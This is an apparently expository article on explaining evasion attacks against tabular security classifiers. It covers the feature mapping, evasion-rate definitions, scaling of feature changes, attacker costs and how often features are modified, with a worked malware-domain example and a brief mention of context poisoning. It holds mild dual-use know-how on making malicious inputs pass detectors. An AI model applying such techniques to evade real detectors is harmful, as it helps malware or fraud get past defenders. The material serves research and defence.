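# Explaining evasion attacks on classifiers: feature changes and feature dependence

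## What an evasion attack changes and what an explanation of it should say

An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained classifier gives it the wrong label, without changing the classifier. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, an attacker can rewrite parts of a malicious file until a malware detector labels it benign. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, traces such attacks to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Research on them grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found effective alterations by following the gradient. They calculated which small change to the input would change the classifier's output most.

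Much of the research since then concerns images, where the attacker changes many pixels by amounts too small to notice and no single pixel is of much interest. In tabular data, which intrusion detection and credit scoring both use, each column has a name and a meaning, so it makes sense to ask which columns an attack changed and why those. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, found 53 studies that introduce or apply attacks on tabular models.

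### Objects, features and the adversarial pair

A tabular classifier labels an object, such as a file, a traffic log or a loan application, using features that software computes from it. Each feature is a number or category, such as the file's size or the applicant's income. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write this computation as a function φ, the feature mapping, which takes an object z to a vector of features x = φ(z). The classifier is a second function, f, which takes x to a label.

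After the attack there is an altered object z′ with its own vector x′ = φ(z′). The two vectors x and x′ form an adversarial pair, and their difference

d = x′ − x

has one entry for each feature. An entry of zero means that the feature did not change. Categories have to become numbers before anyone can subtract them, usually through one column of zeros and ones per possible value, so a switch from "employed" to "unemployed" appears as two non-zero entries in d.

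An evasion attack does not change the model f. Its parameters, the numbers fixed in training, stay the same, and the original input x would still get its original label. In poisoning, as NIST defines it, the attacker instead tampers with the training data or the parameters. The definition of evasion also does not depend on how the attacker found x′. Some attackers know the whole model and others can only query it, but in both cases an explanation has to account for the pair of vectors x and x′.

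Recent tabular foundation models such as TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL classify a row using a set of labelled example rows, called the context, that is supplied with it. The context affects the decision without changing the parameters, so for these models "the same classifier" has to mean the same context as well as the same parameters. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) altered 10 of 2,000 context rows to link a planted marker to the label "benign", and TabPFN-2.5 then classified as benign about 96 percent of malicious network records carrying that marker. This attack is poisoning even though it left the parameters unchanged. In their evasion experiments, the attacker could change neither the model nor the context.

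The classifier's label must also be wrong for the altered object. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a loan applicant whose employment status changes from employed to unemployed. Only one feature changes, but the applicant is now a worse risk, so a classifier that switches to rejection has made no mistake.

### A small example

Suppose a company classifies the web domains that machines on its network contact. The object is a traffic log, and five features describe the traffic with each domain. Two machines carry malware that connects to a domain the attacker controls. In a single action, the attacker makes the malware open 20 more connections, 18 of which return HTML, the format of ordinary web pages.

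| Feature | Before (x) | After (x′) | Standard deviation | Weight per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 10,000 | 14,000 | 20,000 | −1.0 |
| Connections | 20 | 40 | 50 | +0.5 |
| Hosts | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Connections per host | 10 | 20 | 10 | −0.8 |
| Share of connections returning HTML | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

"Hosts" are the machines that contacted the domain. The standard deviation measures how much a feature ordinarily varies from one domain to another. The classifier is linear. It divides each feature by its standard deviation, multiplies the result by the feature's weight, and adds these products and a constant of 1.75.

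score = 1.75 − 1.0 × (bytes / 20,000) + 0.5 × (connections / 50) + 0 × (hosts / 5) − 0.8 × (connections per host / 10) − 0.1 × (HTML share / 0.2)

A positive score means malicious and a negative score means benign. The score falls from +0.6 to −0.4, so the classifier labels the domain benign while the malware continues to use it.

The numbers are invented, but the features resemble real ones. In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) attacked a neural network that classified domains from the web logs of an enterprise with over 100,000 hosts. The network's 89 features included the total number of connections, the average number per host and the fraction of connections with HTML content.

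### Attacks on the vector and attacks on the object

In the example, the attacker changed the traffic, which changed its features. Many published attacks change the features directly. They start from x and search for a vector of changes δ such that f(x + δ) is the label the attacker wants, usually within some limit on the size of δ. Researchers call this a feature-space attack, and they call an attack that changes the object itself a problem-space attack.

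Working on the feature vector is convenient because the search becomes an ordinary optimisation problem, but it is hard to turn the resulting vector back into an object. Pierazzi and colleagues explain that the feature mapping usually has no inverse, because different objects can share the same features and some vectors belong to no object. In the domain classifier example, setting connections per host to 20 and leaving the other four features alone would lower the score to −0.2, and the domain would pass. But no traffic log has those features, because 20 connections from 2 hosts is 10 per host.

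Real experiments produce vectors like this. When Chernikova and Oprea ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard method from image research, on their domain classifier, one altered vector had a single host, 233.56 connections and an average of 59.94 connections per host. With one host, the average must equal the total, and the number of connections must be whole. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, point to a similar problem in PDF files. Adding an object to a file and changing nothing else always makes the file larger, but an attack on the vector can add the object and reduce the file size at the same time.

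Attacks on the object avoid this, but Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions they have to meet. The attacker must have an available way to make the change, the object must keep its function, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive routine preprocessing such as the removal of unused code. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack copied working code from benign Android apps into malicious ones. Copying code this way also adds whatever else the code needs to run, so the final vector is x + δ + η, where η stands for the side effects. They also proved that an attack on the object can exist only if a suitable attack on the vector exists. The converse is false, so a successful attack on vectors is a warning about the model but does not yet show that anybody can evade it.

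How much the gap matters in practice seems to depend on the features. In early experiments, Tong and colleagues retrained PDF malware detectors on altered vectors and then tested them with EvadeML, a tool that edits actual PDF files. The retraining gave inadequate protection to detectors that used the file's structure, but it worked for detectors that used its content and metadata.

Newer studies differ on whether an attack should change the object itself or only its feature vector. *REPLICANT* (2026) modifies Android malware itself, using code fragments whose effect on the features is known in advance. The attack in Li's *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) works on vectors but changes only features that the sender of the traffic sets directly, such as the number of packets sent. Li acknowledges that this falls short of replaying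 real traffic, since it can still break relations between features, such as the one between bytes sent and mean packet length. Nassiri and colleagues let every feature change freely and describe their results as a vulnerability of the model, which need not correspond to traffic that anyone could send.

Real attackers may never compute a feature vector. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping or blurring images, rather than optimisation.

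### The evasion rate and its limits

Studies usually summarise an attack in one figure, the evasion rate or attack success rate. With y for the true label, a careful definition is

evasion rate = (number of pairs with f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y) / (number of pairs with f(x) = y).

Both Li and Nassiri and colleagues count this way, over inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, instead divides the number of wrong labels after the attack by the number of all inputs. This counts the classifier's ordinary mistakes as successes of the attack, unless someone first removes the inputs it already got wrong. Without that step, an attack that altered nothing would have a success rate of 8 percent on a classifier with an error rate of 8 percent. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare without checking the denominators.

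Even a well-defined evasion rate leaves out how many features an attack changed and whether the resulting vectors are possible. In Chernikova and Oprea's 2019 results, the Carlini–Wagner attack evaded their domain classifier about 98 percent of the time. Their own attack, which keeps related features consistent, did so 98.3 percent of the time at the same limit on the distance between x and x′. The Carlini–Wagner attack changed almost every feature and produced impossible vectors, while theirs changed about four features on average. When they repaired the Carlini–Wagner vectors by recomputing the features that depended on others, only 2 of 412 still evaded the classifier. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that the TabularBench benchmark has since begun to filter out adversarial examples that break such rules, so at least some newer rates refer to vectors that satisfy the stated constraints.

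A high rate is also weak evidence that the particular changes mattered. Nassiri and colleagues compared their attack with random noise of the same maximum size, measured in standard deviations of each feature. On one set of network records, with a limit of 0.05 standard deviations, the attack beat noise against TabICL by 35 percentage points. At a limit of 0.50 the lead was only 0.6 points, because noise alone changed nearly as many labels. An explanation of the attacker's choices at that limit would therefore describe changes that were barely more effective than random ones. On a second dataset, the lead against the same model grew from 0.1 to 51 points as the limit rose. Each experiment therefore needs its own noise control, because a result from one dataset does not carry over to the next.

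*TabAttackBench* adds further measures, including proximity, the average distance between x and x′. This helps, but a distance still combines all the features into one number, so two attacks can have the same evasion rate and average distance without changing any of the same features.

### Four questions for an explanation

An explanation of an attack should recover the feature-by-feature detail that these summaries discard, including how far each feature moved. The vector d gives these changes in raw units, so they must be scaled before a change of 4,000 bytes can be compared with a rise of 0.4 in the HTML share.

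Finding out how often the attack modifies each feature requires examining many pairs and counting those in which the feature changed. A single pair is not enough. The domain in the example gained connections, but that might be the attacker's regular method or an accident of this one case.

An explanation should also show whether a feature changed on its own or because another one did. In the example, the attacker didn't set out to change the number of connections per host, but that ratio doubled because the connections doubled and the hosts stayed at two. A list of altered features would show four changes, although the attacker took only one action. Li's grouping of features shows how common this issue is in network data. Of the 41 features in NSL-KDD, an old and widely used intrusion dataset, Li classifies 20 as under the sender's direct control, 9 as under the sender's indirect influence,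 and 12 as out of the sender's reach.

Finally, an explanation should show whether each feature's change affected the classifier's decision. A feature can change a lot with almost no effect on the decision, or change in a direction that works against the attacker. In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) estimated that 36 percent of feature changes, averaged over their models, worked against the attacker.

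Researchers mostly judge which features mattered by attribution, which gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to the classifier's output on one input. The two most common methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. Each feature is a player, and its attribution is the average difference it makes to the output when it joins the features already present, over every possible order of joining (*When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, 2026). LIME makes many perturbed copies of the input, runs the classifier on them and fits a simple model to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. If the simple model is linear, its coefficients serve as the attributions. Attributions from both methods depend partly on the method's assumptions. SHAP, for instance, needs a rule for how to treat a feature as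 absent, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also warn against reading an attribution as a causal effect, meaning how the prediction would change if someone intervened on the feature. Attributions can also change when the predicted class does not. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, kept a classifier fixed and rounded one feature, age, to a few values. Depending on the rounding, the predicted class changed for between 0.8 and 5.8 percent of people, while between 45 and 94 percent kept the same class but had a large change in their SHAP attributions.

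## Size of change: why raw differences mislead when features have different scales

The raw size of a change is the feature's entry in the vector d:

d_j = x′_j − x_j

where j numbers the features. It keeps the feature's own unit, which makes a single change easy to read: the malware in the domain example caused 4,000 more bytes of traffic. The trouble starts when someone ranks the changes, because the ranking then compares bytes with connections and connections with fractions. By raw size, bytes come first and the HTML share comes last. Dividing each change by the feature's standard deviation reverses the order.

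| Feature | Raw change | Raw change with kilobytes | Percentage change | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 4,000 | 4 | 40% | 0.2 |
| Connections | 20 | 20 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Connections per host | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Share of connections returning HTML | 0.4 | 0.4 | 400% | 2.0 |

Changing the units can change the raw ranking. If the logging tool records kilobytes, the change of 4,000 bytes becomes 4 and drops from first place to third. If the tool also reports the HTML share as a percentage, the change in that share becomes 40 and moves from last place to first. The standard deviations scale with the units (20,000 bytes are 20 kilobytes), so the last column of the table stays the same.

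The same difficulty arises with real records. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024), He, Ouyang and colleagues ran DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change needed to cross a classifier's decision boundary, on medical records. For one patient, the attack raised blood glucose from 74 to 191.86 and body mass index from 29.70 to 59.85. The raw change in glucose is almost four times as large as the change in body mass index. But the researchers call the new body mass index unrealistic, whereas doctors see the new glucose value in patients with impaired glucose tolerance.

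Percentages remove the unit by comparing each change with its starting value:

percentage change = 100 × (x′_j − x_j) / |x_j|

Percentage change is undefined when the starting value is zero, as when none of a domain's connections returned HTML before the attack. Zeros are common in tabular security data because most files and domains lack most of the things a detector counts. Adding a small constant to the denominator avoids dividing by zero, but the result then depends on the constant. A rise from 0 to 5 is 500 percent with a constant of 1 and 5,000 percent with a constant of 0.1. Percentages also depend on which of two complementary shares the feature records. In the same traffic, the HTML share rose from 0.1 to 0.5, or 400 percent, while the share of connections returning anything else fell from 0.9 to 0.5, or 44 percent.

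### Dividing by a feature's spread

A scaled change compares d_j with how much the feature ordinarily varies. There are three common ways to measure that variation:

- change divided by range: d_j / (max_j − min_j)
- change divided by standard deviation: d_j / s_j
- change divided by interquartile range: d_j / (Q3_j − Q1_j)

Here s_j is the square root of the average squared distance of the feature's values from their mean. A quarter of the values lie below Q1 and a quarter above Q3, so the interquartile range covers the middle half. The sign of the result gives the direction of the change, and its absolute value gives the size.

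*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), an attack on tabular classifiers, scales each change by the feature's range and by default limits the largest change to 1/30 of that range. However, the range depends on only two values, so a single outlier can stretch it. Suppose a log covers 1,000 domains. For 999 of them, traffic runs from almost nothing to 200,000 bytes, and the last is a software-update server with 10 million bytes. A change of 4,000 bytes is 0.02 of the range without the server, but only 0.0004 with it. A limit of 1/30 would let the attacker add about 6,700 bytes without the server and about 333,000 with it.

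The standard deviation uses every value, but it squares the distances from the mean, so extreme values still count heavily. Including the server raises it from 20,000 to over 300,000, which reduces the attacker's 4,000 bytes from 0.2 standard deviations to about 0.013. Deleting the server would solve the problem here, but not for a feature with heavy tails, where very large values are part of normal behaviour. Some heavy-tailed distributions have no finite variance, and the standard deviation of a sample from one tends to keep growing as the sample grows. If one analyst logged the network for a week and another logged it for a year, they would then report different scaled changes for the same attack.

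One extreme domain hardly changes the interquartile range, so it is the safer choice for traffic volumes and file sizes. For a bell-shaped feature, the interquartile range is about 1.35 standard deviations, so dividing a change by it gives a smaller number than dividing by the standard deviation, and the two results are not interchangeable. The division is impossible when the middle half of the values are identical. For example, if 80 percent of domains have a value of zero, Q1 and Q3 are both zero, and so is the interquartile range.

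The standard deviation also causes problems when it is close to zero. A flag that equals 1 for one domain in 10,000 has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so changing it from 0 to 1 counts as about 100 standard deviations. That change will top almost any ranking, even if the classifier ignores the flag. On the range scale, the same change is 1. Analysts can set a minimum spread or list nearly constant features separately. If they set a minimum, they have to state it, because it determines the reported size of every change in features whose spread falls below it.

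A different approach compares positions instead of distances. Let F_j(v) be the share of reference objects whose value for feature j is at most v. The shift in percentile rank is

F_j(x′_j) − F_j(x_j).

If 60 percent of domains have at most 10,000 bytes and 66 percent have at most 14,000, the attack that raised its domain from 10,000 to 14,000 bytes moved it up by 6 percentage points. Outliers have little effect on this measure, since each counts as one domain however extreme it is, and taking logarithms of the feature first doesn't change the result. However, the measure can miss large changes at the ends of the scale. An attack that took the busiest domain from 10 million bytes to 100 million would have a shift of zero, because that domain was already at the top. In a crowded part of the distribution, a trivial change can move a domain past many others.

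### Which objects set the scale

All these scales require a set of reference objects, which can be the whole dataset, the attacked object's original class, or the target class that the attacker wants it to join. Suppose half the domains are malicious, with an average HTML share of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and half are benign, with an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.18. The standard deviation over all domains is then 0.20, as in the example. The attack's change of 0.4 equals 8 standard deviations of the malicious domains, 2.2 of the benign domains, and 2.0 of the whole dataset.

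Measuring the change against the original class shows how far the attacker departed from normal malicious behaviour. An analyst who wants to know whether the altered domain now stands out can compare it with the target class, but needs to consider its new position as well as the distance it moved. At 0.50, the domain is about half a standard deviation above the benign average, so a change that was very large for malware produced an ordinary value for a benign site.

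Scaling features by their standard deviations over the whole dataset can make an attacker's changes look smaller than they would on a within-class scale. If a share p of the objects belongs to one of two classes, the overall variance equals the average variance within the classes plus p(1 − p) times the squared gap between their means. Pooling therefore inflates the standard deviation most for the features that separate the classes best, because their gaps are widest relative to their spread. An attacker has good reason to change those features. The overall standard deviation also depends on class balance, and if only one domain in 1,000 is malicious, it is practically that of the benign domains.

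Some indirect evidence favours taking the scale from the target class. In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021), Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues trained detectors of Windows malware on altered feature vectors. They limited the alterations using the spread and correlations of either all the training files or only the benign ones. At every attack size but one, the detectors trained with benign statistics came closest to a detector whose designers knew which features real attacks would alter. The paper's explanation is that benign statistics steer the alterations towards the class that attackers want to imitate. This helps to predict where attacks will go, but it does not settle which scale best describes a change already made.

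### Adding the changes into one distance

Most attacks and benchmarks combine the entries of d into a single distance, usually one of three norms:

- L1 norm: ‖d‖₁ = Σ |d_j|, the sum of the absolute changes
- L2 norm: ‖d‖₂ = √(Σ d_j²), the straight-line distance
- L-infinity norm: ‖d‖∞ = max |d_j|, the largest single change

The L1, L2 and L-infinity norms don't correct for units. For the raw changes in the domain example, they are 4,030.4, 4,000.06 and 4,000. All three in effect measure the change in bytes, and the other features could have changed several times as much with little effect on the totals. Dividing each change by its feature's standard deviation gives norms of 3.6, 2.28 and 2.0, and the HTML share contributes most to each.

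A reader can't interpret a limit such as "L-infinity at most 0.5" without knowing how the features are scaled, and papers don't always make this clear. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) divides numeric features by their standard deviations but describes its limit of 0.5 as 50 percent of each feature's range. In a few thousand values from a bell-shaped distribution, the range spans six or more standard deviations, so a limit of half the range allows changes at least six times as large as a limit of half a standard deviation.

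The choice of measure can also change which attack appears smaller. He and colleagues (2024) compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every feature by the same amount in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. On breast cancer data with a logistic regression classifier, DeepFool's changes were larger than FGSM's by the L2 norm (1.70 against 1.53) but smaller on a measure that divides each change by the feature's standard deviation and adds the results (1.86 against 1.99). Feature scale may not fully explain the reversal, because the second measure also adds absolute changes, whereas the L2 norm squares them.

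Even after features are scaled the same way, equal distances can mean different things on different datasets. *TabAttackBench* scales every numeric feature by its range. On Higgs, a dataset of particle collisions, the attacks with an L-infinity limit produced average L2 distances of only 0.19 to 0.25, yet for most models every altered vector was a statistical outlier. On a dataset of electricity prices, the same attacks produced distances of about 0.89 against logistic regression, and across all the models 60 to 88 percent of the altered vectors were outliers. One possible reason is that a few extreme collisions stretched the ranges and made large changes look small. Another is that the changes broke correlations between features, which the benchmark's outlier test takes into account by using the Mahalanobis distance. The range-scaled distances alone are not enough to tell which explanation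 is right.

### Why categories do not fit

Categorical features pose a separate problem when they are one-hot encoded, with one column of zeros and ones per possible value. Switching between any two categories then has an L1 distance of 2, an L2 distance of √2 (about 1.41) and an L-infinity distance of 1, so moving from one version of Android to the next counts as much as moving from Android to an iPhone. If the numeric features run from 0 to 1, a single switch also adds more to the L2 distance than taking a numeric feature from its minimum to its maximum.

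Dividing by the standard deviation does not help much with one-hot columns. A column that equals 1 for a share p of the objects has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Switching an object to a category that contains half the objects changes that category's column by 2 standard deviations, while switching it to one that contains 1 percent changes the column by about 10. The result depends on how rare the new category is and does not measure how much the switch matters.

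He and colleagues (2025) start from this imbalance. Switching a category from [0, 1, 0] to [1, 0, 0] uses up a large, fixed part of an attack's distance limit, while a small numeric change may cause a misclassification just as well and use much less of it. A tight limit therefore rules out most category switches, while a loose one lets numeric features move unrealistically far.

With an L-infinity limit of 0.3, the attack can turn [0, 1, 0] into [0.3, 0.7, 0.3] at most. The second entry is still the largest, so converting the vector back into a category restores the original one. In the 2024 study by He and colleagues, FGSM and a related attack that takes several smaller steps, both with this limit, never changed anyone's sex or race. The researchers concluded that the attacks could not change one-hot features and had no rule against changing them. If such an attack appears to have "avoided"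 sensitive categories, that is an effect of the encoding. Later results are similar but less uniform. On two datasets in *TabAttackBench*, four of the five attacks changed at most about 1 percent of the one-hot columns when the target was a neural network, but the fifth changed about half of them.

The 2025 study gets around this problem by moving the attack into a different space. It trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each row of the table into a vector of 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstructs the row from it. Categorical and numerical features share this compressed space, so one distance applies to both. The attack makes a small change to the compressed vector and decodes the result into an ordinary row.

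The study then measures how unusual the altered rows are instead of how far they moved. Its outlier rate is the share of compressed vectors that lie too far from those of the training data, and its main measure is

in-distribution success rate = attack success rate × (1 − outlier rate).

On a phishing dataset, FGSM fooled a simple neural network 94.6 percent of the time, but every altered row was an outlier, so its in-distribution success rate was zero. The new attack had a success rate of 98.0 percent and an outlier rate of 17.8 percent, for an in-distribution success rate of 80.6 percent. A fixed distance limit does not reliably prevent outliers. With the same limit of 0.5 on every dataset, FGSM's outlier rate against this type of network ranged from 0 percent on two datasets to 100 percent on two others.

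The new measure also has weaknesses. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attacks that both succeed and stay in distribution only if success and being an outlier are statistically independent. With both rates at 50 percent, the formula gives 25 percent, while the true share could be anything from 0 to 50 percent. The method also depends on how well the autoencoder reconstructs the data. On a credit dataset of 1,000 people, it recovered only about 74 percent of the category values correctly, and the attack succeeded against the same type of network only 9.4 percent of the time. Poor reconstruction also makes attacks harder to explain, because about a quarter of the category values in that dataset would differ between x and x′ even if the attack had altered nothing. A distance in the compressed space does not show how far any particular feature moved.

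Simpler treatments keep the original features. The 2024 study suggests Gower's distance, which averages a score for each feature. A numeric feature's score is its change divided by its range, and a categorical feature's score is 1 if the category switched and 0 if it didn't. This avoids double counting one-hot columns but still treats all switches alike. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave categories out of their range-scaled distance and limit changes to them only by capping the number of features changed. An explanation can also list the old and new values for each switch, since "employed to unemployed" is more informative than a distance of 1.41.

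### What a change costs the attacker

The standard deviation measures how much a feature varies among the reference objects, which may be unrelated to how hard the feature is to change. In the domain example, 4,000 more bytes and one more host are both changes of 0.2 standard deviations. Adding the bytes is easy because the malware only has to request larger pages, but adding a host requires infecting another machine. The direction of the change also matters, since removing a host only requires shutting down one copy of the malware. Ranges, interquartile ranges and percentile ranks have the same limitation because they are also calculated from the data, without considering the attacker's situation.

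Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, made this case in 2023 with the example of a fraud detector. They ask whether raising a payment from $200 to $201 is an imperceptible change, and whether switching the device from Android to iPhone is. They also question why imperceptibility should matter, since a fraudster who can get $2,000 past the detector will not mind that the change is visible. In place of a distance they use a cost function, which in their experiments is a sum over features:

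c(x, x′) = Σ c_j(x_j, x′_j)

The cost of changing a feature can be measured in dollars. Increasing a feature can cost a different amount from decreasing it, and each switch between categories can have its own cost, so the fixed distance between categories in one-hot encoding no longer matters.

They also subtract the cost from what the attacker stands to gain, g, to get the utility of an attack:

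u = g(x′) − c(x, x′)

An attacker who wants a profit of at least τ goes ahead only if u ≥ τ. If altering the object does not affect the gain, the attacker can spend at most g(x) − τ, which is higher for more valuable objects. A change of the same size in standard deviations can therefore be worthwhile for a $2,000 fraud but not for a $200 one. On a dataset of financial transactions, attacks on one neural network earned an average of $125 per altered transaction. This figure depends on the accuracy of the estimated prices for switching the card type, email domain and device.

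Adding up costs by feature can also count a single action more than once. In the domain example, the sum would count the change in connections and the change in connections per host separately, although one action caused both. The authors avoided features that depend on each other and treated the rest as independent.

A compromise is to keep the norm but give each feature its own limit. Erdemir and colleagues replace the uniform limit ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where δ is the vector of changes that the attack searches for, with

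‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε.

If Ω is a diagonal matrix with weights w_j, a feature that changes alone can move by up to ε / w_j. Weights of 1 / s_j scale each feature by its standard deviation, and weights of 1 / (max_j − min_j) scale it by its range. An analyst can also choose other weights based on knowledge about attacks, for instance to allow changes only in the feature groups that known attacks alter.

Another approach bases the weights on how strongly each feature correlates with the label, or on its Shapley value, and gives more predictive features more room to move. The earlier paper *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) does the opposite. It counts changes to important features as larger because a human expert is likely to check those features. Both choices are reasonable for their purposes, since the first reflects where an attack would be effective and the second reflects where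 someone would notice it. But the same change can be small under one set of weights and large under the other, and neither set measures what the change would cost an attacker.

The choice of limits affects how well a trained detector resists attacks. Erdemir and colleagues tested PDF malware detectors against EvadeML, the tool that edits actual files. A detector with ordinary training stopped 11.1 percent of the attacks. Training on vectors altered within a uniform limit raised this to 87.4 percent. With alterations of the same average L2 size, non-uniform limits based on the spread and correlations of features in benign files raised it to 92.9 percent.

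The main objection to cost-based measures is that costs are hard to estimate. Ben-Tov and colleagues point out that they must be set by hand for every new application, and offer the range-scaled change as an automatic substitute. When they edited 11 real phishing pages by hand to match their altered vectors, up to about 55 percent evaded the detector. Because the scaled change was limited, the web addresses needed only minor edits, whereas a drastic change might have required buying a new domain. Other researchers can apply the substitute directly because it needs no cost estimates. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) does so with census, phishing and bank data. The scaled change is still only a rough guide to effort, because adding one character to a web address counts the same in the path, where it is free, as in the domain name, where it requires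 registering a new domain.

Kireev and colleagues answer the objection by saying that a defender only needs a lower bound on the attacker's costs, since a system that withstands cheap attacks will also withstand more expensive ones. Their experiments suggest that choosing the bound is still difficult. Defences that assumed far too small a budget left the attacker with high profits. On the transaction data, training against an attacker with a large budget of 30 lowered accuracy from 0.77 to 0.66, below the 0.685 they obtained by ignoring every feature the attacker could change. They list the need to estimate the attacker's costs, budget and gains as the main limitation of their work.

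Lower bounds on cost are even less useful for explaining an attack than for defending against one, because they don't show which change cost the attacker more. If adding a host costs at least $5 and registering a domain costs at least $1, the domain may still have cost more. To rank the changes, an analyst needs estimates of their actual costs.

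## Frequency of change: how often an attack modifies each feature

The size of a change, even when scaled or priced well, does not show whether an attack changes that feature every time or only occasionally. The modification frequency does. For feature j over n adversarial pairs, it is

m_j = (number of pairs in which feature j changed) / n.

If an attack on 200 domains changed the bytes in 150 of them, the modification frequency of bytes is 75 percent.

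Studies more often report the number of features changed in each pair, written ‖d‖₀ and called the L0 norm. For binary features, L0 is the same as the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of zeros and ones differ. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* that if a spam filter's features record which words an email contains, L0 is the number of words the spammer added or removed.

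The average L0 is the sum of the modification frequencies of all features, so attacks with very different frequencies can have the same average. An average of 2 could come from an attack that changes the same two features in every pair, or from one that spreads its changes evenly over 100 features, modifying each in 2 percent of pairs.

The number of updates is a separate quantity, because an attack that works in steps can change one feature many times. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) describes such an attack on PDF malware detectors that count keywords. Against a linear classifier, it kept raising the count of the keyword with the highest weight until that count reached its limit, then moved on to the next keyword. Five to ten modifications were almost always enough, and they could all add the same keyword, for an L0 of 1. One update can also change several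 features when they depend on each other, as Chernikova and Oprea stress.

### Frequency and size together

For absolute changes, the mean size over all pairs is a product:

mean size over all pairs = modification frequency × mean size when changed.

Suppose the domain classifier also uses registration age (the time since someone registered the domain), and an analyst collects ten adversarial pairs. In every pair, the attacker increases the number of bytes by 0.2 standard deviations. In one pair, the attacker also moves the malware to a much older domain, which raises registration age by 5 standard deviations.

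| Feature | Modification frequency | Mean size when changed | Mean size over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 100% (10 of 10) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Registration age | 10% (1 of 10) | 5 | 0.5 |

Registration age ranks first by mean change over all pairs but last by frequency. An analyst who saw only the means might conclude that this attacker relies on old domains, which is wrong in nine cases out of ten. The frequencies alone would not show the very large change that may have decided the tenth case. The report should therefore include both how often each feature changes and the mean size of the change when it does.

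### What counts as a change

Some attacks change nearly every feature by a tiny amount. In their 2024 study of imperceptibility, He and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack against a linear classifier on breast cancer data with 30 features. It changed 29.7 features on average, almost as many as FGSM's 29.9. But the largest change to any feature of an input averaged 0.0009 for Carlini–Wagner, against 0.3 for FGSM.

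A tolerance t_j deals with this problem by counting a change only if |d_j| > t_j. For whole-number features such as connections, the natural choice is to count any change of at least one. For continuous features, the tolerance can be the smallest difference the logging tool records, or a small fraction of the standard deviation. In the ten pairs, a tolerance of 0.25 standard deviations would cut the frequency of change for bytes from 100 percent to zero. Reporting frequencies at two tolerances shows how much they depend on the tolerance.

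With one-hot encoding, switching one category changes two columns, so the measured frequency also depends on whether a study counts original features or columns. He and colleagues counted features, while *TabAttackBench* counts columns. On Adult, a dataset of census records, the benchmark encodes 8 categorical features as 99 columns. Switching all eight categories would change only 16 columns, or 16 percent, but PGD, which repeats FGSM in smaller steps from a random starting point, changed about half of the 99. Most of these changes therefore cannot be valid switches, although the paper suggests that PGD can handle categorical features. More likely, the random start shifts every column slightly, and clipping negative values to zero then undoes about half of the shifts. Converting each vector back into categories before counting would remove this effect.

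An analyst also has to decide whether to include failed attempts. Suppose 40 of 100 attempts succeed, and a feature changes in 36 of the successes but only 6 of the failures. Its frequency is 90 percent among successful attempts and 42 percent among all attempts. Only the second figure describes how the attack behaves overall.

Published averages often leave unclear whether they include failed attempts. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019), an attack that could add at most 25 features evaded one Android malware classifier 33 percent of the time and changed 1.89 features on average. If the failed attempts had used all 25 changes, the average would have been above 16, so either they stopped early or the average excludes them. On a second dataset, the same attack always succeeded and changed 13.57 features on average, so the lower count on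 the first dataset does not mean that its classifier was easier to evade.

A failed attack can look subtle because it changes few features. *TabAttackBench* treats a lower share of changed features as better imperceptibility. In that benchmark, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed 0 percent of features against logistic regression on two datasets, so it could not have evaded the classifier.

A frequency of zero can also mean that the attacker could not change the feature. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) counts 17 modifiable features among the 2,381 in BODMAS, a malware dataset. Changing any of the others would break the file or stop it from working. Even if an attack changed all 17 in every file, the average frequency over all 2,381 features would be 0.7 percent. On a set of Android apps with 16,978 features, the same researchers allowed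 changes only to the 200 or 1,000 features that a selection procedure ranked as most significant, so the rest have a frequency of zero because of the researchers' rule. A frequency table should list such features separately from those that the attack could have changed but didn't.

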